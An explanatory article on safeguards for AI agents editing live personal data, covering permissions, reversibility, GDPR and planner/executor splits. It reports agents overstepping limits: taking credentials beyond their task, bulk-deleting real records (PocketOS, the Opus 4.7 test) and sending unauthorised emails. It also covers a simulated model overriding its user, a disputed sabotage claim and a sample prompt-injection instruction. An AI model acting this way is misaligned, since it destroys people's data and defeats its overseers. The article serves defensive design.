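# AI agents working on live personal data: separating planning from execution and requiring human approval for permanent changes

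## Agents with write access to personal records

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, over a series of steps, to pursue a goal a person has set. Many agents write code. Others work on stored information about people, for example by sorting an inbox, merging duplicate entries in an address book, renaming files in an archive or correcting rows in a company's customer database. A personal data store is a collection of records by or about identifiable people. An agent with write access to one can change and delete records as well as read them.

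Some changes that agents make to personal records are permanent, and language models make mistakes that their users do not foresee. Precautions against this include having one model or phase plan the work and another carry it out, requiring a person to approve permanent deletions, running the agent in a confined environment, and keeping written records of instructions and decisions across long sessions. How much these precautions can achieve depends on how the agent accesses the data.

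### From a request to a changed record

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a surrounding program, called the harness, to read or change files. If a user types "remove the duplicates from my contacts", the harness sends the model that request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names one action, such as a search for entries that share a phone number. The harness checks the call against its permissions, runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. The model may then propose another call, such as a deletion, and the loop continues until the model proposes no more calls or the harness stops it.

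Harnesses differ in when they ask the user for approval. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier (a second model that judges whether a proposed action should go ahead) makes most of these decisions instead. File reads and text searches are not reviewed because they cannot modify anything.

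To act on a mail server or a database, the harness needs a credential, such as a password, key or token. The server grants the same access to any person, script or agent that presents a valid credential. If the token permits the deletion of every message, the agent can delete every message, whatever the user asked for. Agents also sometimes seek credentials beyond the one they started with. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began to search configuration files for other tokens. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a later example, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly.

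A model works from a limited amount of text, called the context window. It holds the user's request, the standing instructions, and the tool calls so far with their results, so a large inbox can fill it quickly. A harness can make room by replacing older text with a summary (compaction), but anything the summary omits is no longer available to the model.

An instruction can lose its influence on an agent even while it remains in the context window. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), researchers replayed a run in which Mythos 5 had strayed onto real systems during a hacking exercise, and inserted a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context window, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. That fell to 55% after one further turn of the model's own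 activity, and to 40% after three. These percentages are probably a poor guide to how an agent would behave in an inbox, because Mythos 5 did worse than its sibling models on related tests and agents managing personal records aren't asked to hack anything. But Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A permission in the harness determines whether a tool call runs, even if the model proposes one that its instructions rule out.

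### Whose records, and whose loss

Some personal data stores hold the user's own records: an inbox, a photo archive, a list of contacts. When an agent deletes an inbox, as one has done, the person who gave it access is also the person who loses the messages. That person could weigh the convenience against the risk beforehand, and is well placed to notice what has gone missing. (The separation is not perfect. An address book consists of other people's phone numbers, and if the agent leaks it, they are the ones who get the calls.)

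When an agent works on an organisation's records about its customers, patients or members, the organisation chooses the agent, the credential and the backup arrangements. It suffers when things go wrong, as the company PocketOS did after an agent deleted its data, but much of the loss falls on people who had no say in those choices and may never learn that an agent was involved.

In a disputed case from November 2026, Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking startup Keeper, claimed that Claude agents added a rule to the company's code that discarded members' skin-tone preferences, although the engineers had asked to keep them unless they hurt accuracy. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that, by Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.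 The rule threw out a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the blue eyes too. Anthropic denies secret sabotage. The evidence comes from Keeper itself, and Kozloski had asked a rival Google model specifically to check for sabotage, which is a leading question. Still, if the figures are roughly right, members lost preferences because of a decision that engineers and agents made without them.

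### Live databases, commit and rollback

A live database is the one an organisation's running services read and write, as opposed to a copy used for testing. Most databases let a program group several changes into a transaction. The changes take effect together when the program commits the transaction. Until then, the program can cancel them all, which is called a rollback.

An address book in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has two rows for Ana Ruiz, one current and one out of date, and an agent needs to delete the old one. The agent sends `BEGIN` to open a transaction, then a `DELETE` for every row with the name Ana Ruiz. The database reports two rows deleted, one more than intended, so the agent sends `ROLLBACK`, which restores both. Other users never see the rows disappear, because an unfinished transaction is invisible to their sessions, as EnterpriseDB's *How to work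 with PostgreSQL transactions* (2023) explains. If the agent had sent `COMMIT` instead, both rows would have been gone.

The protection depends on that opening `BEGIN`. PostgreSQL's manual page *BEGIN* describes the default "autocommit" mode, in which the database commits each statement as its own transaction as soon as it succeeds. The mistaken `DELETE` would then take effect at once, and a later `ROLLBACK` could not undo it. According to the PostgreSQL manual, some client libraries issue `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` automatically, so whoever connects an agent to a database has to find out how that connection behaves.

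### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, instructions planted in what the agent reads, and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. One user in the incident log asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project), and the agent issued a command to delete the branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. An agent working with everyday data might similarly write to people unasked. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, mentions rare instances of the model sending unauthorised emails to complete a task. Anthropic considers overeagerness hard to catch because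 the action looks like reasonable problem-solving.

An agent can make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. Search Engine Journal reports that during one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of an online form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An agent that presses "delete" on a contact list, expecting an "are you sure?" screen, makes the same error.

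Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads, works because tool results enter the same context window as the user's request. For example, an agent sorting an inbox may read an email that says "forward the last ten invoices to this address" and do so. The software developer Simon Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files or clearing a production database. He has some reason to when agents work on personal data, because anyone who knows an email address can put text into its inbox, and any customer can put text into a customer database that has a free-text field. Accidents can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also adapt to get past a defence.

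Anthropic calls a model misaligned when it pursues a goal of its own. The clearest examples involving personal files come from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a payment to himself. In one run, the model passed facts from his files to a lawyer. After Marcus told it to stop taking actions, it warned his investors. Many readers will side with the model, but the same access would let an agent override its user for a bad motive. The researchers were looking for failures, and they caution against reading much into how often they found them.

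### Whether the fourth reason occurs in practice

In its March 2026 article, Anthropic wrote of misaligned models, "We don't currently see this in practice". Its later statements complicate this claim but do not quite retract it.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name like the target's. It recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment failures, which Anthropic called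 "two forms of misalignment" on September 9. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic added that it had found no goals beyond the assigned task and thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

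In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained the incidents, and later walked this back. Separately, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in an August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

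If misalignment is defined narrowly, as a model having a goal of its own, Anthropic's position on its own models stands, though there is at least one awkward case elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues cite an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer to coerce him into accepting code he had rejected. Anthropic does now classify a severe form of what it used to call overeagerness as misalignment. Milder forms continue to appear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, lists further cases of Claude working around restrictions. Anthropic judges their real-world impact minimal and knows of none that involved customer data.

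The label affects which defence can work, though it would matter little to someone whose records had vanished. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Better information mostly did not help with Mythos 5. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45%. The model abandoned its original plan only when it was told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet. These were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence about how an agent would treat a contact list, but better evidence against any safeguard that relies on the model's own account of what it is doing.

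### The controls

Anthropic gives the same defence for all four reasons, which is to block the action. Relying on one barrier to do this is risky. After reviewing the July incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. Four controls are worth considering for live personal data, and all of them depend on the agent being unable to obtain a stronger credential during its task.

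- Split roles, with a planner that inspects the data and writes down the changes and an executor that alone has the power to make them, are there to stop an overeager or hijacked model from turning its latest idea straight into a deletion.
- An approval gate, a point that the work cannot pass until a person has approved, is there to stop changes that the user never authorised, whatever led the agent to propose them.
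- Confinement in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach, keeps an honest mistake from spreading and a hijacked agent from sending data out.
- Written records of the plan, the approvals and the completed steps guard against the loss of an instruction or a decision when a long run outgrows the context window.

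## What makes a change to stored data irreversible

Requiring a person to approve permanent changes only helps if someone can tell which changes are permanent, and the command alone doesn't reliably show this. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's row from a company's database. An engineer can restore the row the next day if the company copies the database to a second provider every night, but the deletion is permanent if the company keeps no copies.

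Whether a change is reversible depends on which copies of the old data remain, who can restore them, and how long they last. A copy may sit on a server that the data's owner cannot reach, or the owner may have full access to a backup that a scheduled job will overwrite on Sunday. Calling a deletion irreversible therefore makes little sense without saying for whom and from when. "Permanent deletion" here means a removal after which no copy remains that the owner can restore. A soft delete marks or moves a record so that it no longer appears in normal use but can still be restored.

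### From an open transaction to a sent email

A change the database has not yet committed is the easiest to reverse, because the agent can still roll it back, as it did with the two Ana Ruiz rows. PostgreSQL also rolls back an open transaction if the connection drops.

A soft delete stays reversible after the commit. Mail services move deleted messages to a trash folder. Databases often use an extra column, with a name like `deleted_at`, and the application hides every row that has a date in that column. Anyone with the right access can restore the record until a person or a timer empties the trash. If the agent's credential also permits emptying the trash, the agent can still delete permanently with two tool calls.

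Once a record has left both the live store and the trash, recovery depends on a separate backup. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a fund with $124 billion that would have lost everything it stored with Google if it had not also kept a backup with another company. Google's replication between regions did not stop the deletion. Replication keeps copies identical, so it protects well against a broken disk but poorly against a command that someone should not have run. Restoring a backup, however, loses every change made since the backup ran, and to recover a single row an engineer usually has to load the whole backup beside the live database and copy the row across.

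Some deletions also remove the backups needed to undo them. If an agent clears space on a laptop by deleting a photo folder, and the owner kept the backup in a subfolder, both are lost. Similarly, if a hosting company stores a disk's backups on the disk itself, deleting the disk deletes the backups too.

Changes are hardest to reverse when their effects have left the data store. Deleting a sent email from the sender's mailbox leaves the recipient's copy in place. The "undo send" button in some mail programs works only because the program waits a few seconds before sending the message. Withdrawing the link to a shared file stops new downloads, but people who already have the file keep it. If an agent forwards an address book to a stranger, the owner's copy is still intact, but a backup can't restore the owner's control over who else has one.

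A change can also become permanent simply because time passes. A mistaken deletion that one click could undo in March can be impossible to undo by June, because the trash empties after a set number of days and the backups that contain the record later expire.

### Edits, merges and dependent rows

Overwriting a field can destroy data without deleting any record. If an agent mistakenly replaces a correct phone number, nothing goes to the trash and the number of rows stays the same. Unless the table keeps a history of old values, the previous number survives only in backups. The owner may not call that number for months, and by then the backups may have expired. Approval rules should therefore treat an overwrite as a deletion of the old value, because a gate that checks only for the word `DELETE` would let it through.

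Merging two records is even harder to reverse. Suppose the two Ana Ruiz entries belong to a mother and daughter with the same name, and an agent combines them, keeping the newer phone number and joining the notes together. Separating them requires both original records, which a backup can supply. But if colleagues have since logged three calls and a change of address under the merged entry, nobody can tell from a backup which Ana each of them belongs to. A merge gets harder to reverse as people add to the merged record, even if the backup is kept forever.

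Deletion can also spread from one table to others. In a customer database, each row in the orders table usually holds a customer's ID. By default, PostgreSQL blocks anyone from deleting a customer who still has orders. But a database designer can choose `ON DELETE CASCADE`, which deletes the orders along with the customer, or `ON DELETE SET NULL`, which keeps the orders but blanks out the customer's ID. With `CASCADE`, deleting one customer may remove hundreds of orders, yet PostgreSQL counts only the rows deleted from the table named in the command, so an agent would see "1 row deleted" and report success. With `SET NULL`, restoring the customer's row later doesn't reconnect it to the orders.

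Rows that refer to deleted data sometimes help with recovery, because they preserve traces of it. *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, a post by a developer using the name obmakesomething, describes an ordinary software bug that deleted rows from a ledger of users' credits instead of removing only the personal details. The team tried to rebuild the ledger from references in a table of orders, but recovered only a very small subset of the rows they expected. They then added a trigger, a rule inside the database that blocks any deletion from the ledger. The trigger would also stop an agent from deleting those rows, as long as the agent's credential does not let it remove the trigger.

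### How PocketOS lost its production database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live production database that those companies relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X about 30 hours later.

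The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it came across a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that the company did not know it could also delete volumes.

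The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation. This took nine seconds. The backups were also deleted, because Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself. The newest backup that PocketOS could still use was three months old.

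The deletion happened even though, according to Crane, both Cursor's built-in prompt and PocketOS's project rules warned against destructive commands. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is plausible, but the model composed it after the event, and it is not a log of what led to the deletion.

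Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than a day later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of them. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Rental companies that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, the payment service, kept billing them.

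Accounts of the case conflict on several points. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. The date must be 24 April, because Crane describes a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. Crane's version, which includes the credential mismatch, is more specific and comes from the company itself.

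According to Abdelwahab's article on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway already had a safeguard, which the agent bypassed, apparently without trying to. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and the customer could cancel it in that time. The older API endpoint that the agent called had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay there and now also postpones the deletion of the backups.

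A token meant for web domains gave an agent the power to delete PocketOS's records, and Railway and PocketOS disagree about why. Crane complains that customers cannot restrict Railway's tokens, so each one gives its holder power over everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available, though he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

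On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, but did not say whether anything was missing. The claim that PocketOS got all of it back comes from Railway, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says "apparently in full". The OECD summary, also dated 27 April, reports significant data loss, which fits the situation over the weekend better than the outcome.

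### Permanent for the customer, recoverable by the host

The recovery was possible because Railway had more copies of the data than its customers could see. Abdelwahab explains that, besides the backups a customer sets up, Railway keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. He adds that the API call had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not say which copy the data was restored from.

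Other Railway customers got a different answer. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used the same API command and deleted the wrong one of two volumes, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". If Railway was already keeping disaster backups of every volume, as Abdelwahab's article suggests, a copy of that customer's data may well have existed at the time. Nothing in the thread indicates that anyone checked for one.

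After the PocketOS recovery, a children's science-education business lost its bookings, customer list and financial records to `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, an SQL command that deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, its representative, posting as docrocket-mad, cited Railway's article and asked for the same kind of recovery. Railway refused. PocketOS's agent had deleted a disk, which Railway treats as a failure of its infrastructure, but in this case the disk was intact and the database had run a valid command from its own user. Railway would not reverse a single command unless the customer had set up backups. The customer had saved the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the tables from PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, its record of changes, so the data may still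 have been recoverable by someone with the skill to decode the log.

On Saturday 25 April, the PocketOS data appeared lost to Crane, who had no way to restore it, but Railway could still recover it. By the definition given above, the deletion was permanent because the owner had no recent copy it could restore. The data came back three days later, but an approval decision comes before the deletion, and at that point nobody at PocketOS could have counted on the recovery, since Railway's own staff were telling customers that the command was final. It is safer to count only copies that the owner has already restored from in a test, or that someone is clearly obliged to restore. An agent's opinion about whether data can be recovered is weak evidence either way. An agent from the company Replit once wrongly told its user that he could not recover a deleted database.

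This standard could be too strict. It treats many deletions as permanent that a helpful hosting company would reverse, and if each one needs approval, people will face a lot of requests. The owner can mostly fix this by setting up a trash folder that the agent cannot empty, or a backup that someone has tested. Most deletions then stop being permanent and need no special approval. Sent messages and shared files remain permanent whatever the owner does.

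The backup should also be out of reach of anything that might destroy or lock the original. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that in May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS incident, Google Cloud took Railway offline by blocking its account. Even if a block erases nothing, a company that keeps its database and backups in one account can't restore either while the account is blocked.

How long a copy must last depends on how soon someone will notice the error. Railway's 48-hour period would have been enough for PocketOS, whose founder was writing to Railway within ten minutes. But a small firm whose agent deletes something at 5 p.m. on a Friday would lose the copy at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. A wrong merge in an address book may go unnoticed for months, so 48 hours would give almost no protection. Recovering data also does not reverse all the effects of losing it,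 and PocketOS's recovery on Monday came too late to help the people who had stood at rental desks on Saturday.

### When the law requires recovery, and when it requires erasure

Organisations that hold records about people have legal duties concerning the loss of those records. In the EU, these duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on a controller's behalf.

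Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. An agent can therefore cause a breach without any theft, by wiping a customer table, overwriting addresses or emailing a list of patients to the wrong person. It is arguable whether every mistake by an agent is a "breach of security". An agent that deletes a database with a token taken from an unrelated file looks like a clear case, but it is less clear when an agent stays within its permissions and misreads a name.

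Under Article 33, a controller must report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. PocketOS's customers seem to have been American, but a European controller that discovered a similar loss on a Friday afternoon would have until Monday afternoon to report it. Crane didn't learn until Monday that his data still existed, so a company in his position might have to report a loss before knowing whether it was permanent.

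Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk. The measures it lists include the ability to restore availability of and access to personal data in a timely manner after a physical or technical incident. If an organisation lets agents write to its customer records but has never tried to restore a backup, it has only weak evidence that it can do this.

Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, can require an organisation to delete personal data permanently. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection regulators, lists six grounds on which a person can have their data erased. They include withdrawn consent, unlawful processing, and data that the organisation no longer needs for its original purpose. It also lists five exceptions, such as a legal obligation to keep the data or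 its use in a legal claim. When a ground applies and no exception does, an agent that only hides the record has not completed the erasure.

An agent can therefore fail an erasure request by deleting too little or too much. The UK kept a near-identical law after leaving the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office guidance *Right to erasure* gives the example of a former employee who asks a company to erase everything it holds about them. The company can refuse to erase the salary details it must report to the tax authority. An agent that responds by deleting every row with that person's name may destroy records the company must keep by law. Organisations find these exceptions hard even without agents. When 32 European regulators examined the practices of 764 controllers, the EDPB rated overall compliance as "average" and listed uncertainty about the exceptions among seven recurring problems.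 Another was weak anonymisation, where a controller removes names instead of deleting the data but leaves enough to identify the person.

Erasure has to reach backups as well as live systems, but good backups are hard to alter. The ICO accepts that erased data may stay in a backup until the normal schedule overwrites it, as long as the organisation puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime, meaning that it does not use the backup for any other purpose. The organisation must also tell the person plainly what will happen to the backup copies. Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012) lists the safeguards the ICO suggested for data put beyond use under the earlier Act: the organisation has no intention of using the data, gives no other organisation access to it, keeps it secure, and commits to deleting it permanently when this is technically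 feasible. In the EU, the EDPB found inconsistent practices, and says only that it may consider further guidance on erasure in backups and on what "without undue delay" means for them.

Restoring a backup can undo an erasure. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier, which would have brought back the record of any renter whose data had been erased on request during those months. An organisation can prevent this by keeping a list of erased records outside the backup and deleting those records again after every restore. The list should identify records by an internal number, because a list of names would retain personal data that people had asked to have erased.

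UK organisations must respond to an erasure request without undue delay and within one month at the latest. That allows time for a short quarantine before the final deletion, during which someone can notice that the agent picked the wrong person with the same name. If the organisation has already shared the data, it cannot recall the copies itself, so it must tell each recipient about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

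None of these duties fall on someone who uses an agent to tidy their own photos or family address book, because Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts processing by a private individual in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". The companies that supply the mail service or the agent are still bound by the GDPR for the data they process. The exemption also does not cover a freelancer's inbox full of clients' messages, which is not purely personal. In the Lindqvist case of 2003, under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page. A user whose agent published their contact list could lose the exemption for much the same reason.

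## Splitting the work between a planner and an executor

Checking whether a deletion is permanent means finding out which other tables depend on the row, which backups contain it and when those backups expire. An agent can do this with read-only access, which is the basic reason to split the work between a planner and an executor. The executor can be a second model, a script or a service.

Products that separate planning from execution may run them at different times, use different models for them or give them different authority. People often confuse these arrangements, which protect against different risks.

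### Separation in time, by model and by authority

When the work is split by time, the agent starts in a read-only phase and later enters a phase in which it can make changes. A person can read the plan before the agent changes anything, and the agent can look through the whole address book before it edits any entry. Once the second phase begins, however, the agent can do everything it could have done without the read-only phase.

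When the work is split by model, one model writes the plan and another carries it out. The planner is usually the stronger and more expensive model. This split may improve the plan or reduce the cost, but it does not limit what either model can do.

In a separation by authority, the planner's credential doesn't allow it to write. For example, a PostgreSQL administrator can create an account for the planner that has only the `SELECT` permission, which lets it read data. The server then rejects any `DELETE` the planner sends, whether the planner was overeager or a malicious email hijacked it.

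Using separate phases or models for planning and execution does not by itself separate their permissions. If PocketOS had let one model plan in a read-only phase and a second model carry out the plan, the second could still have found the Railway token and deleted the volume. Even a planner with a read-only database account would have been dangerous if it could open the file containing the token and send requests to Railway. A single model can do both jobs with separate permissions if it plans in a session with a read-only credential and a new session receives the write credential after someone approves the plan.

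A read-only planner can still do harm. It may have read every message in an inbox, and if it can also reach the internet, it can send those messages to somebody.

### Separation of duties

Accountants have long used the same safeguard. In a well-run office, the employee who enters an invoice cannot also release the payment, so fraud takes two people. NIST, the US standards agency, lists this principle as AC-5 in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under AC-5, an organisation identifies and documents the duties that need separating, then defines access authorisations that support the separation. Two employees who share a password would not satisfy AC-5 even if their job titles differed, and neither would two models that share a credential.

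NIST aims to make it hard for one person to abuse their access without an accomplice. The comparison with models is imperfect. A payments clerk may refuse a suspicious invoice, but an executor that carries out every plan it receives adds no check. A planner without write access can then delete a customer table by writing the deletion into the plan. Two copies of the same model may also misread a record in the same way.

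Separate credentials therefore help most when something between the planner and the executor can block an action. This can be a person, a program that compares row counts with the plan, or a limit on the executor's own credential. For example, an executor that tidies an inbox needs permission to move messages to the trash, but not to empty the trash.

### Plan mode and opusplan

Claude Code's plan mode separates planning from execution in time. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, runs shell commands to explore and writes a plan, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can change the plan in a text editor before approving it. On approval, the user chooses which permission mode the session switches to, such as one where the user reviews each edit or one where the auto-mode classifier makes most decisions.

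Shell commands can also change data, and the harness can still run them during planning. Where auto mode is available, the classifier decides by default which commands run. Otherwise, the harness asks the user to approve any command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only commands. A shell command can connect to a database with any credential the session can reach, so only the classifier or the user may be able to stop a `DELETE` during planning.

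The protection is even weaker if the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, because the harness then no longer blocks edits during planning and nearly all commands run without review. The only remaining protection is the instruction telling the model to plan and not act, and PocketOS's agent also had instructions against destructive commands.

Other products restrict planning differently. In plan mode, the coding assistant Continue limits its own tools to read-only ones but leaves every MCP tool available, according to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside services, so an agent connected to a mail account through MCP could still delete mail while planning. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes an agent for a platform on which companies keep their data. The agent can run SQL statements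 that change tables in agent mode but is limited to read-only operations in plan mode. The protection such a limit gives depends on what enforces it. If the harness only hides some tools, a gap in the filter exposes an account that can still write, but if the database server itself refuses write commands, they fail even when they get past the filter.

Claude Code's `opusplan` setting also divides the work between two models. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, it uses a model from the company's Opus line in plan mode and one from the cheaper Sonnet line for execution. On Anthropic's service, these are currently Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. On Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models from several companies, the default pair is Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so an older model makes the changes. If an employer's settings exclude every Opus model, Sonnet does the planning too. Both models work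 in the same session and have access to the same credentials.

### A plan that the person can edit

Plan mode asks the user to judge a plan that the agent has already written. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, present a research prototype from Microsoft in which the two write it together, which they call co-planning. If the request is unclear, the lead agent first asks a question. It then shows a plan as a series of steps in plain language, and the user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes by message. Execution starts only when the user presses "Accept" or types the word. (The prototype has a separate mechanism for approving risky actions later on.)

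Mozannar and colleagues expect co-planning to catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to correct, since a run may last hours. They also expect it to let users add knowledge that the agent lacks. In their example, an agent plans to search Amazon for a Surface laptop charger, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it and changes the step. A similar correction could save records in a database. An agent may plan to delete everyone who left a sports club before 2020. The club's secretary knows that a leaving date of 1 January 2000 marks people whose real date was lost in an old import, which the agent could not learn from the table.

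Mozannar and colleagues present these benefits as hypotheses, and they acknowledge that a plain-language plan can express far less than a Python program, though more users can understand it. This limitation matters more for changes to stored data. "Delete members who left long ago" is easy to read but barely specifies which records to delete. The exact SQL condition does specify them, but few users can read it. A plan can include both versions, along with the number of records the condition selects and a few examples. The secretary doesn't need to know SQL to notice a current committee member among the examples.

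### What the plan has to contain

For the club's agent to delete the records of people who left before 2020, the planner has to write down at least six things.

- **The target.** This is the exact server, database and table, in a form the executor can check before it starts. A mistaken target was behind both PocketOS's deletion and that of the other Railway customer who used the same command.
- **The selection rule.** "Former members" is too vague. `left_on < '2020-01-01'` is exact, but the planner also has to settle the awkward cases, such as people who left and later rejoined. A blank leaving date fails this test in SQL, so the rule silently keeps those rows.
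- **The expected counts.** The planner might find 412 members and 1,930 payment records that a cascade would delete with them. It has to count the payments separately, because PostgreSQL's own count will leave them out.
- **The order.** The executor should copy the rows elsewhere and check the copy before it deletes anything. If payments must survive for the club's accounts, it has to detach them from the members first.
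- **The stopping conditions.** These include any error, any count that differs from the plan, and any selected record that someone has edited since the planner read it.
- **The way back.** The plan should identify the copy that would restore the rows, who can use it and when it expires. If there is no such copy, the plan should call the deletion permanent, so that the person approving it knows.

The executor stops if it finds 411 members instead of the expected 412 because the club's staff keep using the database while the agent plans. The missing row could belong to someone who rejoined yesterday and whose old record is about to change. The two totals can also match by accident if one person has dropped out of the selection and another has entered it. Comparing lists of record numbers instead of totals catches this.

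### The cost of a split

Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word (unrelated to the access tokens that serve as credentials). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10. The table applies these prices to an invented job in which execution uses ten times as much input as planning.

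| | All on Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 plans, Sonnet 5.5 executes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning (200,000 in, 20,000 out) | $0.80 + $0.40 = $1.20 | $0.80 + $0.40 = $1.20 |
| Execution (2 million in, 150,000 out) | $8.00 + $3.00 = $11.00 | $4.00 + $1.50 = $5.50 |
| Total | $12.20 | $6.70 |

The split saves 45%, all of it during execution. Running the whole job on Sonnet would cost $6.10, so the stronger planner adds 60 cents. If the planner were Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells for demanding reasoning at $8 and $40, the split would still cost only $7.90.

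Sonnet achieves the full saving only if it needs no more tokens than Opus for the same work. It costs half as much per token, so it saves nothing if its mistakes and retries double the tokens used in execution.

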